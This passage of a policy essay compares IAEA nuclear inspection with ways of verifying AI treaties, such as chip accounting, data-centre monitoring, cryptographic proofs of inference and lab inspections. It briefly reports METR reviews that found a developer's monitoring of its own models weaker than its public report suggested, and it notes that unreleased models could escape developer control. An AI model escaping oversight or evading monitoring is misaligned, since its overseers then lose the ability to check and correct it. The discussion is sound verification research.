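| Usual notice | A day to a week, depending on the material | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting |

The protocol would have covered some of what inspectors missed at Tuwaitha, because it would have let them ask to see the building next door at two hours' notice. The equipment reports also help, because if a supplier reports selling centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no enrichment work, the agency can ask the buyer where the parts went.

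But the protocol still limits when and where inspectors can go. They may not check the additional information mechanically or systematically. They can visit many places outside nuclear sites only to resolve a specific question or inconsistency. At a location that the state has not declared, they may take environmental samples, but a state that cannot provide access there may try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means. A government that wanted to delay an inspection could argue over what these clauses require.

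### Evaluating a state as a whole

With more kinds of evidence, the agency could work out how a particular country might make a bomb and then look for signs of each step, a method called *acquisition path analysis*. One path might start with fuel taken from a declared reactor and continue in a hidden reprocessing plant. Another might start with undeclared ore and use no declared site. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how analysts estimate the time a state would need to complete each path. They use a model of a secret plant with standard processing times and account for the country's existing industry, equipment and knowledge. A path that takes two years or less counts as near term, one of two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term.

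The agency sets higher detection goals for short paths and for paths that involve sensitive material. It then sets a target for how well it should detect each step, and a team of specialists on the country chooses the inspections and desk work to meet that target. For undeclared steps, the agency relies mainly on visits under the protocol and on analysis at headquarters, where staff compare the state's reports with images, trade data and published research. By mid-2025 the agency had used the latest version of this method to draw up plans for 45 countries.

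Almost all of these countries could expect the same number of field visits as before, or fewer. The agency is therefore shifting its effort towards the most likely paths without increasing it much. This makes sense with a fixed budget, but an error in the analysis now matters more. A method that ranked paths by plausibility might well have placed Iraq's magnets low, since nearly everyone thought the technique obsolete. The agency also already had most reason to trust the 45 countries, because it applied the revised procedure first to states with the broader conclusion.

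### Who gets the broader conclusion

A state needs both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to qualify for the conclusion. The European Union's figures for 2025 imply that 138 states had both and that a little over half of them received the conclusion. The statement for 2024 breaks down the 190 states under safeguards that year in more detail. The categories below follow the IAEA's summary.

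| States in 2024 | Number | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Both agreements, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards agreement only | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | Nothing |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
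| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed |

Most of the states without the broader conclusion are under no suspicion. For the 61 states, the agency had the legal tools but had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. The 31 had not accepted the protocol, so inspectors lacked the information and access to reach a conclusion. In the 15, the old protocol suspends the agency's right to inspect and the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material, so the agency has almost nothing on which to base a conclusion. Another three NPT parties had no safeguards agreement in force.

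Progress has been slow. In 2022, 74 of the 134 states with both agreements had the conclusion, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Three years later, four more states had both agreements, but only one more had the conclusion.

Governments value the broader conclusion. The United Arab Emirates publicised its fourth in a row in November 2026, and Rasheed, in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, explains that it lets the agency apply *integrated safeguards*, a combination of measures tailored to the country. In return for opening up, a state can therefore face fewer routine inspections, because diverted spent fuel is less useful to a state that could not reprocess it in secret.

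### Could intelligence and defectors do the work?

Premise 2 of the argument linking verification to legitimacy is that telling whether others comply requires evidence from the places where the risk arises. The history of discoveries seems at first to count against this premise, because outsiders can evidently discover a violation without any right of entry. Routine safeguards missed the Iraqi programme, and Israel found the Syrian reactor before the inspectors did. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that Iranian whistleblowers exposed their country's secret nuclear work and that IAEA inspections followed. Of these programmes, only North Korea's first was exposed by the inspectors' own measurements, and even there American satellites located the two suspect sites.

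Intelligence agencies also miss a great deal. When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty sites. Intelligence can also point to programmes that do not exist. In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned, found no evidence of a revival and showed that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and afterwards found no such programme. American officials made a smaller error about Syria. They told Axios that the newly reported material there was uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, but inspectors who went in found metal, much of it already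 made into reactor fuel.

Inspectors' measurements may also convince governments that foreign intelligence does not. In 2011 the case against Syria rested on foreign intelligence and one restricted visit, and half of the voting governments did not support it. In 2026 the case rested on uranium that inspectors had weighed, and nobody objected. The two cases also differ in other ways, because the first resolution accused a government with powerful allies and the second cleared its successor. Still, a government that distrusts Israel or the United States has little reason to accept their word about a rival's secret plant, and it may be more willing to accept a measurement by an agency on whose Board it can serve.

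Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a claim about detecting violations. The Board found Syria in breach without the access it had demanded, and one good photograph or defector can be enough to start an investigation. The premise is much better supported as a claim about showing compliance. No spy could have established that South Africa had given up all its enriched uranium, because that required access to its records, its staff and the uranium itself. Under an AI treaty, an engineer might reveal a forbidden training run, as whistleblowers revealed Iran's nuclear work, but a government that had really stopped would still need a way to let others check.

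These cases, like the record Baker reviewed, include only violations that were discovered, so nobody knows what share of all violations either method catches.

### The objection that nobody can prove a negative

Sceptics of wider access can accept all of this and still object that there is always another place to inspect. Finding nothing at a hundred places does not rule out a plant at the next one. The broader conclusion means only that the agency found no indication of undeclared material or activities, and it would also find none if a state hid them well enough. Meanwhile, honest states bear the burden of the visits and may trust one another more than the evidence warrants.

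The logical point is correct, but a monitor can raise a cheat's risk of being caught without having proof. Suppose a secret programme needs four sites for three years, and each site has a 3% chance of discovery in any year. The chance that all four stay hidden for the three years is 0.97^12, or about 69%. If wider access and better instruments raise each site's yearly chance of discovery to 10%, the chance that all four stay hidden falls to 0.9^12, or about 28%. That drop might deter a government that would otherwise have taken the risk.

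A search that finds nothing also lowers the estimated chance that a secret programme exists. Suppose that other states initially put that chance at 5%. Three years without a discovery would reduce it to about 3.5% under the weaker system and 1.5% under the stronger one, though it would never reach zero. These figures are illustrative and rest on the doubtful assumption that each site's chance of discovery is independent of the others. A state that is good at hiding one site is probably good at hiding the rest, and a single defector could expose all of them.

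Access also makes concealment harder. A government that cannot hide work in an unvisited building at its declared research centre has to build elsewhere, find staff whose absence will not be noticed and buy equipment that will not show up in its suppliers' reports. Each precaution takes money and time, and adds a secret that someone could reveal. A determined government may still try, as Syria did when it built its disguised reactor, although Syria had not accepted the Additional Protocol and so never faced the stronger system.

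How well this reply works depends on how many sites the hidden work needs and how long it takes. A bomb programme normally requires a chain of plants and several years, which gives monitors many chances to detect it. At the same 10% yearly chance of discovery, a project that needed one site for three months would have a less than 3% chance of being found.

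## Where AI risk sits and what can be checked there

A nuclear bomb programme needs a chain of plants, whereas a forbidden AI training run may need only one site for a few months. The run takes thousands of chips, but one building can hold them all. Monitors also have no single material to follow. Plutonium is dangerous wherever someone takes it, but risk from AI can arise from a computation in progress, a file on a disk or something a researcher knows, and outsiders can observe some of these far better than others.

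### Chips, data centres and training runs

Chips are the easiest to count. According to AI Frontiers, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and makes many of the chips to Nvidia's designs. The sales records of a few firms would therefore show roughly how many AI chips exist, but not where each one is now, since smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still think monitors should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many smaller sites.

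A large data centre is hard to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw about a kilowatt, 10,000 chips need 10 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites can photograph the building, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

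A data centre's operator can see much more of a training run. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy. Suppose a treaty banned training at certain data centres, and 10 of their 1,000 large jobs were training runs. Software that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 permitted jobs, so only about one flagged job in six would be a training run. The 95% figure also comes from operators who were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are.

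### Models, weights and know-how inside companies

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 2026, describes an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the report's other main model. An unreleased model can still do harm, for example by escaping its developer's control or by speeding up the design of more dangerous successors. Outsiders who test a company's public products cannot see such a model or what the company lets it do without supervision.

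Stored *weights*, the trained numbers that make up a model, are harder to keep track of. A model with 400 billion of them takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An intact seal on a container is good evidence that the plutonium is still inside, but because copying leaves the original in place, someone could copy weights over the network without breaking the seal on a server. Investigators who find a copy can compare it with a fingerprint that the developer registered earlier, but they cannot tell from the original how many copies exist. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

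Research know-how is even harder to observe. Outsiders can read published papers and notice when researchers change employer. But an unpublished method that makes training cheaper may be only a few pages of code, and a researcher can memorize the idea and leave without taking any files. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Monitors could check the limit on scale by accounting for chips, but to check the limit on research they would have to find out what people are working on, mostly by talking to them and reading their records.

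Anyone can download and test the weights of an openly released model, so outsiders can examine it more thoroughly than a model they can reach only through a company's website. But they cannot see who is running it, for what purpose, or how the user has altered it. Because the developer cannot recall a released model, a rule about dangerous models has to take effect before release. Afterwards, monitors could at best watch the chips that run the model, and a small user needs very few chips.

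### What company documents leave out

Rules on frontier AI currently depend on developers' self-reporting. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

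METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has been able to compare the public and internal versions of Anthropic's risk report. The report judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) to be low. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

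Anyone who relied on the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers had a fuller document from Anthropic, but they worked only from that and did not inspect its systems, so they too were relying on a declaration. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but made no redactions.

METR had much wider access for two further assessments in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence was also open to several interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk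 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Access helped METR assess that question in a way that satellite monitoring could not, but everyone without such access has to take much of METR's judgement on trust, which a rival government might refuse to do.

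METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators examine the AI agents that the companies used internally. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have stayed out.

### How often a monitor must look

Most proposals for limiting AI training set a threshold in operations. Four numbers determine how long a developer needs to reach it:

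operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of their top speed. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

and a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. An inspector who came once a year could arrive after the run had finished and find the chips doing ordinary work. To be sure of visiting during the first half of the run, while there is still time to stop it, the inspector would have to come at least every 145 days.

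Larger clusters leave much less time:

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

A run of 10^26 operations takes about a month on 100,000 chips, the same as the IAEA's timeliness goal for separated plutonium. With a million chips, no schedule of visits would be frequent enough, so monitors would need a continuous record of what the chips did.

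Monitors could then balance the accounts, much as inspectors do for plutonium. They would calculate the total work a cluster could have done from the number of chips and the hours they ran, subtract the work already verified, and check whether the remainder is enough for a forbidden run. As at plutonium plants, the weakness is that the margin of error grows with the size of the facility while the threshold stays fixed. Over a year, the cluster of 10,000 chips performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If monitors can account for its work to within 5%, about 6 × 10^24 operations are in doubt, which is below the EU's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the same 5% comes to 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

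### Why compute thresholds wear out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations at first then takes

10^26 / 2^t

operations after t years. After three years that is 1.25 × 10^25, and the cluster of 10,000 chips could train the model in 36 days instead of 289. The treaty would still forbid runs above 10^26 operations, but the danger that its negotiators had in mind would now be well below the limit. They could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring in smaller data centres and more developers, until monitors had to check computers that nobody thinks of as dangerous.

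Meanwhile, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. A fixed threshold that covered only the most advanced models when legislators chose it soon covers many ordinary ones too, so some researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. That would spare developers of ordinary models but leave more room for efficient, dangerous models below the threshold. A single threshold cannot keep up with both rising compute and improving efficiency. The significant quantity for plutonium has been far more stable because it depends on the physics of a bomb.

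Training thresholds also miss some of what makes a model capable. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, only because nobody yet knows how to write a better rule. They expect that agreements may later have to cover *post-training*, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks, and *inference*, the use of the finished model. A developer can also improve a model by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, and the operations spent on the stronger model may not be counted in the weaker model's total.

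### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), one of several designs for verifying rules about AI, starts from a framework used by the IAEA and divides the task into four parts. Monitors must confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that those models have the properties the rules require. They must also account for all the work done in known data centres, and establish that no large data centres or collections of chips are hidden. The first two parts test whether a declaration is correct, and the other two test whether it is complete.

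Baker and colleagues then describe six layers of verification, each of which is meant to cover all four parts if fully developed:

| Layer | How it works | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they compute | Chips whose design and maker both sides trust | Simple versions are common; versions that could withstand a state need research and perhaps new chips |
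| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Installation inside the data centre | Some could be added to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Installation inside the data centre, and samples of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
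| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Staff who can report safely | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | None that the inspected state has to grant | In use; hard to show to others |

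The value of several layers depends on where they overlap. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of exposing a false claim about a declared data centre, together they have an 87.5% chance. But if only one of them works against hidden data centres, a state that builds one faces a 50% chance of exposure, and more checks at declared sites will not raise it. Baker and colleagues expect a cheat to choose the least protected route, so a system is about as strong as its weakest part. The layers are also not fully independent, since whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone who knows about a violation is too loyal or frightened to speak.

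Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the speed and utilisation used above, 5,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Monitoring smaller activities would intrude on far more people, and a violation could be smaller than the margin of error. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. They also judge that states could get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, so for now most of the assurance would have to come from people.

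Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, sort the options differently, into three broad kinds of verification: oversight, in which people examine premises and records; proof, in which mathematics is used to establish facts about a computation; and infrastructure, in which equipment records what chips do. The group, which has both Chinese and Western members, regards the three as complementary. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. Some mechanisms are more mature than others, and the group expects that the United States and China will need more research and testing, and talks with officials and industry, to find arrangements both can accept.

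### Oversight by people with access

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. But Scher and Thiergart argue that ordinary access for inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Governments could immediately arrange for inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results, although building such computers would be difficult.

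Another suggestion is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. When many chips train one model together, they repeatedly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, a full update is about 800 gigabytes, while a long written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow connection to the outside could therefore answer users normally but would be of little use in a training run spread over thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to inspect and monitor the cables, but would not need to read any code. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit would have to tighten over time.

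Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go much further and propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They could question staff and use AI to search the records. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, for example, they would look first at the jobs using the most compute and find out what each was for. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think the scheme needs political will but no new inventions. The obvious drawback is that each side would expose its companies' secrets to its main rival.

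METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest thing to a trial of this idea, and the results are mixed. The evaluators learned things the company had not made public. But even with a cooperative host in a friendly country, they and Anthropic's own researchers remained uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Inspectors would probably find it easier to establish whether a company had started a banned training run than to measure the speed of its research, which was METR's task, but they would be reading logs produced by the inspected side. A government that wanted to cheat would run its secret project outside the inspected laboratory, so whole-lab inspection also depends on finding hidden chips. Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' records with the chips each side declares, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. They are confident this would work because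 so few companies make the chips. The main reason for doubt is the chips that have already been smuggled.

### Proofs about a computation

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without reading anyone's logs. As Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. Until recently, this was far too slow for large AI models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

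In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). A model's provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, and can then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. In *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) reports that in a test on a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, one Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and an ordinary processor could check a proof in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

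Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. Proving every answer is therefore impractical for a large service, but monitors could request proofs for a random sample, much as nuclear inspectors check a random sample of containers. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the reported speed, a single H100 could produce proofs for 300 answers of 1,000 tokens in about 45 minutes. For this to work, the provider must record its answers before it learns which ones the monitors will pick.

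Regulators could use the method to check that a service runs only approved models, and Anthropic suggests that it could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Anthropic would itself be subject to such rules, but the code is public, and computer-checked proofs cover its main security guarantees. A more serious limitation is that a proof covers only the answers somebody submits for proof. It cannot show that no other model is running on other chips, so it tests correctness but not completeness. It also does not show how the model was trained or whether it is safe. Proofs of training, which a treaty limiting training runs would need, are among the least mature of the twenty mechanisms Ansari reviewed.

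The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones to hold the records of what their models did, and that cryptography can prove to outsiders that an event happened without revealing weights or data.

### Equipment in chips and data centres

To monitor training, engineers would have to build the monitoring into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A stronger design adds a second processor, inside a protective case, that monitors all data going to and from the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under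 two years and then attach it to existing chips.

Building meters into new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Over a similar period, other companies and countries may learn to make advanced chips, so a rule that now requires the cooperation of a few manufacturers would then require the cooperation of many. Ansari recommends that designers aim for equipment that shows signs of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than wait for equipment that nobody can tamper with.

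Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, looked for methods that would work even in unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to regulate. In one of their schemes, both sides install simple, single-purpose verification devices in the data centres they want to check, and set up a separate data centre that both have examined and trust. Computers there can analyse sensitive material for compliance without exposing it to the other side.

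Under the scheme, each state must allow foreign equipment into its data centres but need not let foreigners read its files. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after that effort.

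The estimates differ because each design requires a different mix of access and technology. Whole-lab inspection could begin soonest and would expose the most, whereas the shared data centre would expose much less but is years away. Two governments that became alarmed about AI next year could choose only among methods that rely largely on access, but they would have more options if they had already funded the research.

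### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many of these designs borrow from nuclear inspection, which some critics think is a basic mistake. The article in AI Frontiers makes the general argument that AI is too different from nuclear technology. A group of states that controls plutonium and highly enriched uranium can keep others from getting a bomb, but AI has no comparable ingredient. People can copy software and technical knowledge indefinitely, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their models widely. AI is also useful in nearly every part of the economy, whereas nuclear technology has few major uses. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

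A related objection is that nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful amount because someone could build a nuclear weapon with it. The number of operations used to train a model measures the effort that went into it but is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a pathogen, depending on their data and on later training.

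Defenders of verification usually reply that chips can play the role that plutonium plays in nuclear verification. Chips can't be copied like files, and training or running a large model takes thousands of them. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute because it has fewer other uses than electricity or algorithms. The critics of the nuclear analogy point to chip smuggling, expect other countries to catch up in making chips, and note that better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Ansari, who favours monitoring hardware, also thinks the opportunity to do so is closing. The reply is therefore sound for large training runs over the next few years, but weakens as chips spread and algorithms improve.

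The problem of measuring danger is harder to solve. Inspectors with enough access could read the training code and test the finished model as well as count operations, but tests for dangerous abilities are still crude. Scher and Thiergart describe the science as in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. A monitor might prove that a developer obeyed a rule without anyone knowing whether the rule made the model safer. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this difficulty because almost everyone agrees that missing plutonium is dangerous.

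The value of AI rises gradually, which may help verification. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, a small violation matters little, and effective verification is enough. The critics in AI Frontiers allow one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead. In that case AI would resemble nuclear weapons after all, and a threshold with a 5% margin of error would be far too coarse.

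The critics mainly object to non-proliferation, and their argument is weaker against arms control. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centres without preventing anyone else from acquiring AI. Their agreement would still lose much of its value if developers elsewhere could build comparable models on a few chips, or if anyone could download one. The critics recommend replacing nuclear precedents with international standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation, which coordinate the safe use of technologies that many countries already have. Those bodies are the better precedent for openly released models, because inspectors would have no site to visit. But standards alone would not enable the United States or China to find out what the other was training in secret.

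## What a state reveals when it lets others inspect

An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model will probably also learn other things, such as how much computing power the country could put to military use. A government may therefore refuse inspection even when it is following the rule. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

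Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that protected him. The same service had hidden the weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was also helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

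### When a deal is possible

Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why rivals fail to agree, Coe and Vaynman point out, because a state could remove the fear by letting the other side look everywhere. They model two states with a dispute. State B could arm, and state A could monitor it. Under a deal, A offers B better terms and B does not arm. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and the two return to an arms race or a war. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B keeps the deal if

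[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and k is what the attempt costs. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total value both sides save by avoiding conflict. The right side of the formula is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most A can take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out (A always learns of a successful attempt).

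Some invented numbers show the possible outcomes. Let everything in dispute be worth 100 points. Conflict would leave each side with 45, so S = 10. A newly armed B could get 85, so G = 40. If λ = 0.2 and k = 2, the condition becomes

(0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10 ≥ 0.2 × 40 − 2

and A has to detect at least 50% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*. If A's satellites and spies already detect 60%, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

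If they detect only 30%, B has to let inspectors in. B could still expel the inspectors later and arm openly, which would be worth 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 45 − 2 = 51 points to it. A must therefore leave B at least 51 points and can keep at most 49. If A learned enough about B's defences from the inspections to get more than 49 points from a conflict, it would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal. B would foresee this and refuse inspections. The *security requirement* is that inspections must not reveal that much.

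Whether any level of inspection meets both requirements depends on how much military advantage comes with each gain in detection:

| Detected without inspectors | Points that pass from B to A in a conflict for each extra 10% detected | Detection A needs | Most that B can safely allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None, since no inspectors enter | 50% | Not relevant | Deal without inspectors |
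| 30% | 1 | about 57% | 70% | Deal with inspectors |
| 30% | 2 | 70% | 50% | No deal |

A needs more than 50% in the lower rows because a stronger A concedes less under the deal, which makes cheating more attractive to B. In the last row, both states would be better off with an agreement, but every level of inspection is either too weak for A or too dangerous for B. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was.

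The model assumes that each side knows how much the other stands to lose from inspection. But Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that American officials largely failed to see what Iraq stood to lose, so a deal can also fail because one side misreads the other's reasons for refusing. The model fits the years between the world wars better. The great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count, but never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had.

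### Three inspections or seven

Talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled in 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The United States had earlier demanded 20. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that this figure came from a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. If the Soviet Union had held five secret tests in a year and inspectors had picked events at random, seven visits would have had about a 30% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about a 14% chance. Both figures are probably too low, because real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious events.

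In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. He also admitted that a suspicious tremor might occur next to a sensitive defence installation, and hoped the two sides could agree on how to handle such a case. The letter also addressed a misunderstanding about numbers. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The two conversations had no interpreter, according to an official American account, the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Washington asked for seven inspections in February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In April, a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), described a compromise of about 30 inspections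 over seven years.

At a meeting in July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. At the same meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, the Western envoys proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspection. Each side could monitor such tests from outside the other's territory, so Soviet territory stayed closed. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". This matches the model's security requirement almost exactly, because he feared exposing military weakness whether or not there were secret tests to find.

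But there were other motives. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to stay ahead, so they would have disliked a complete ban even with perfect inspection. The American envoy thought that Khrushchev wanted a quick treaty to isolate China. Burr and Montford add that the United States had relied on data that exaggerated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, so the number of inspections it thought it needed was partly a mistake.

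### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missile forces, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately had doubts too. Coe and Vaynman cite an internal warning that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads back through the atmosphere, could reveal American designs.

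When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements in 1972, neither had to admit inspectors. By then, each could reliably count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. They could not see the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's remote monitoring, known as *national technical means*, and not to deliberately hide launchers from it. The number of warheads on each missile remained hidden and unlimited, and both countries added many more.

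Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites with making this deal possible. They also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. The Soviet Union had largely caught up by 1972, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from the effect of better terms for Moscow.

### Measuring a rival's bomb test

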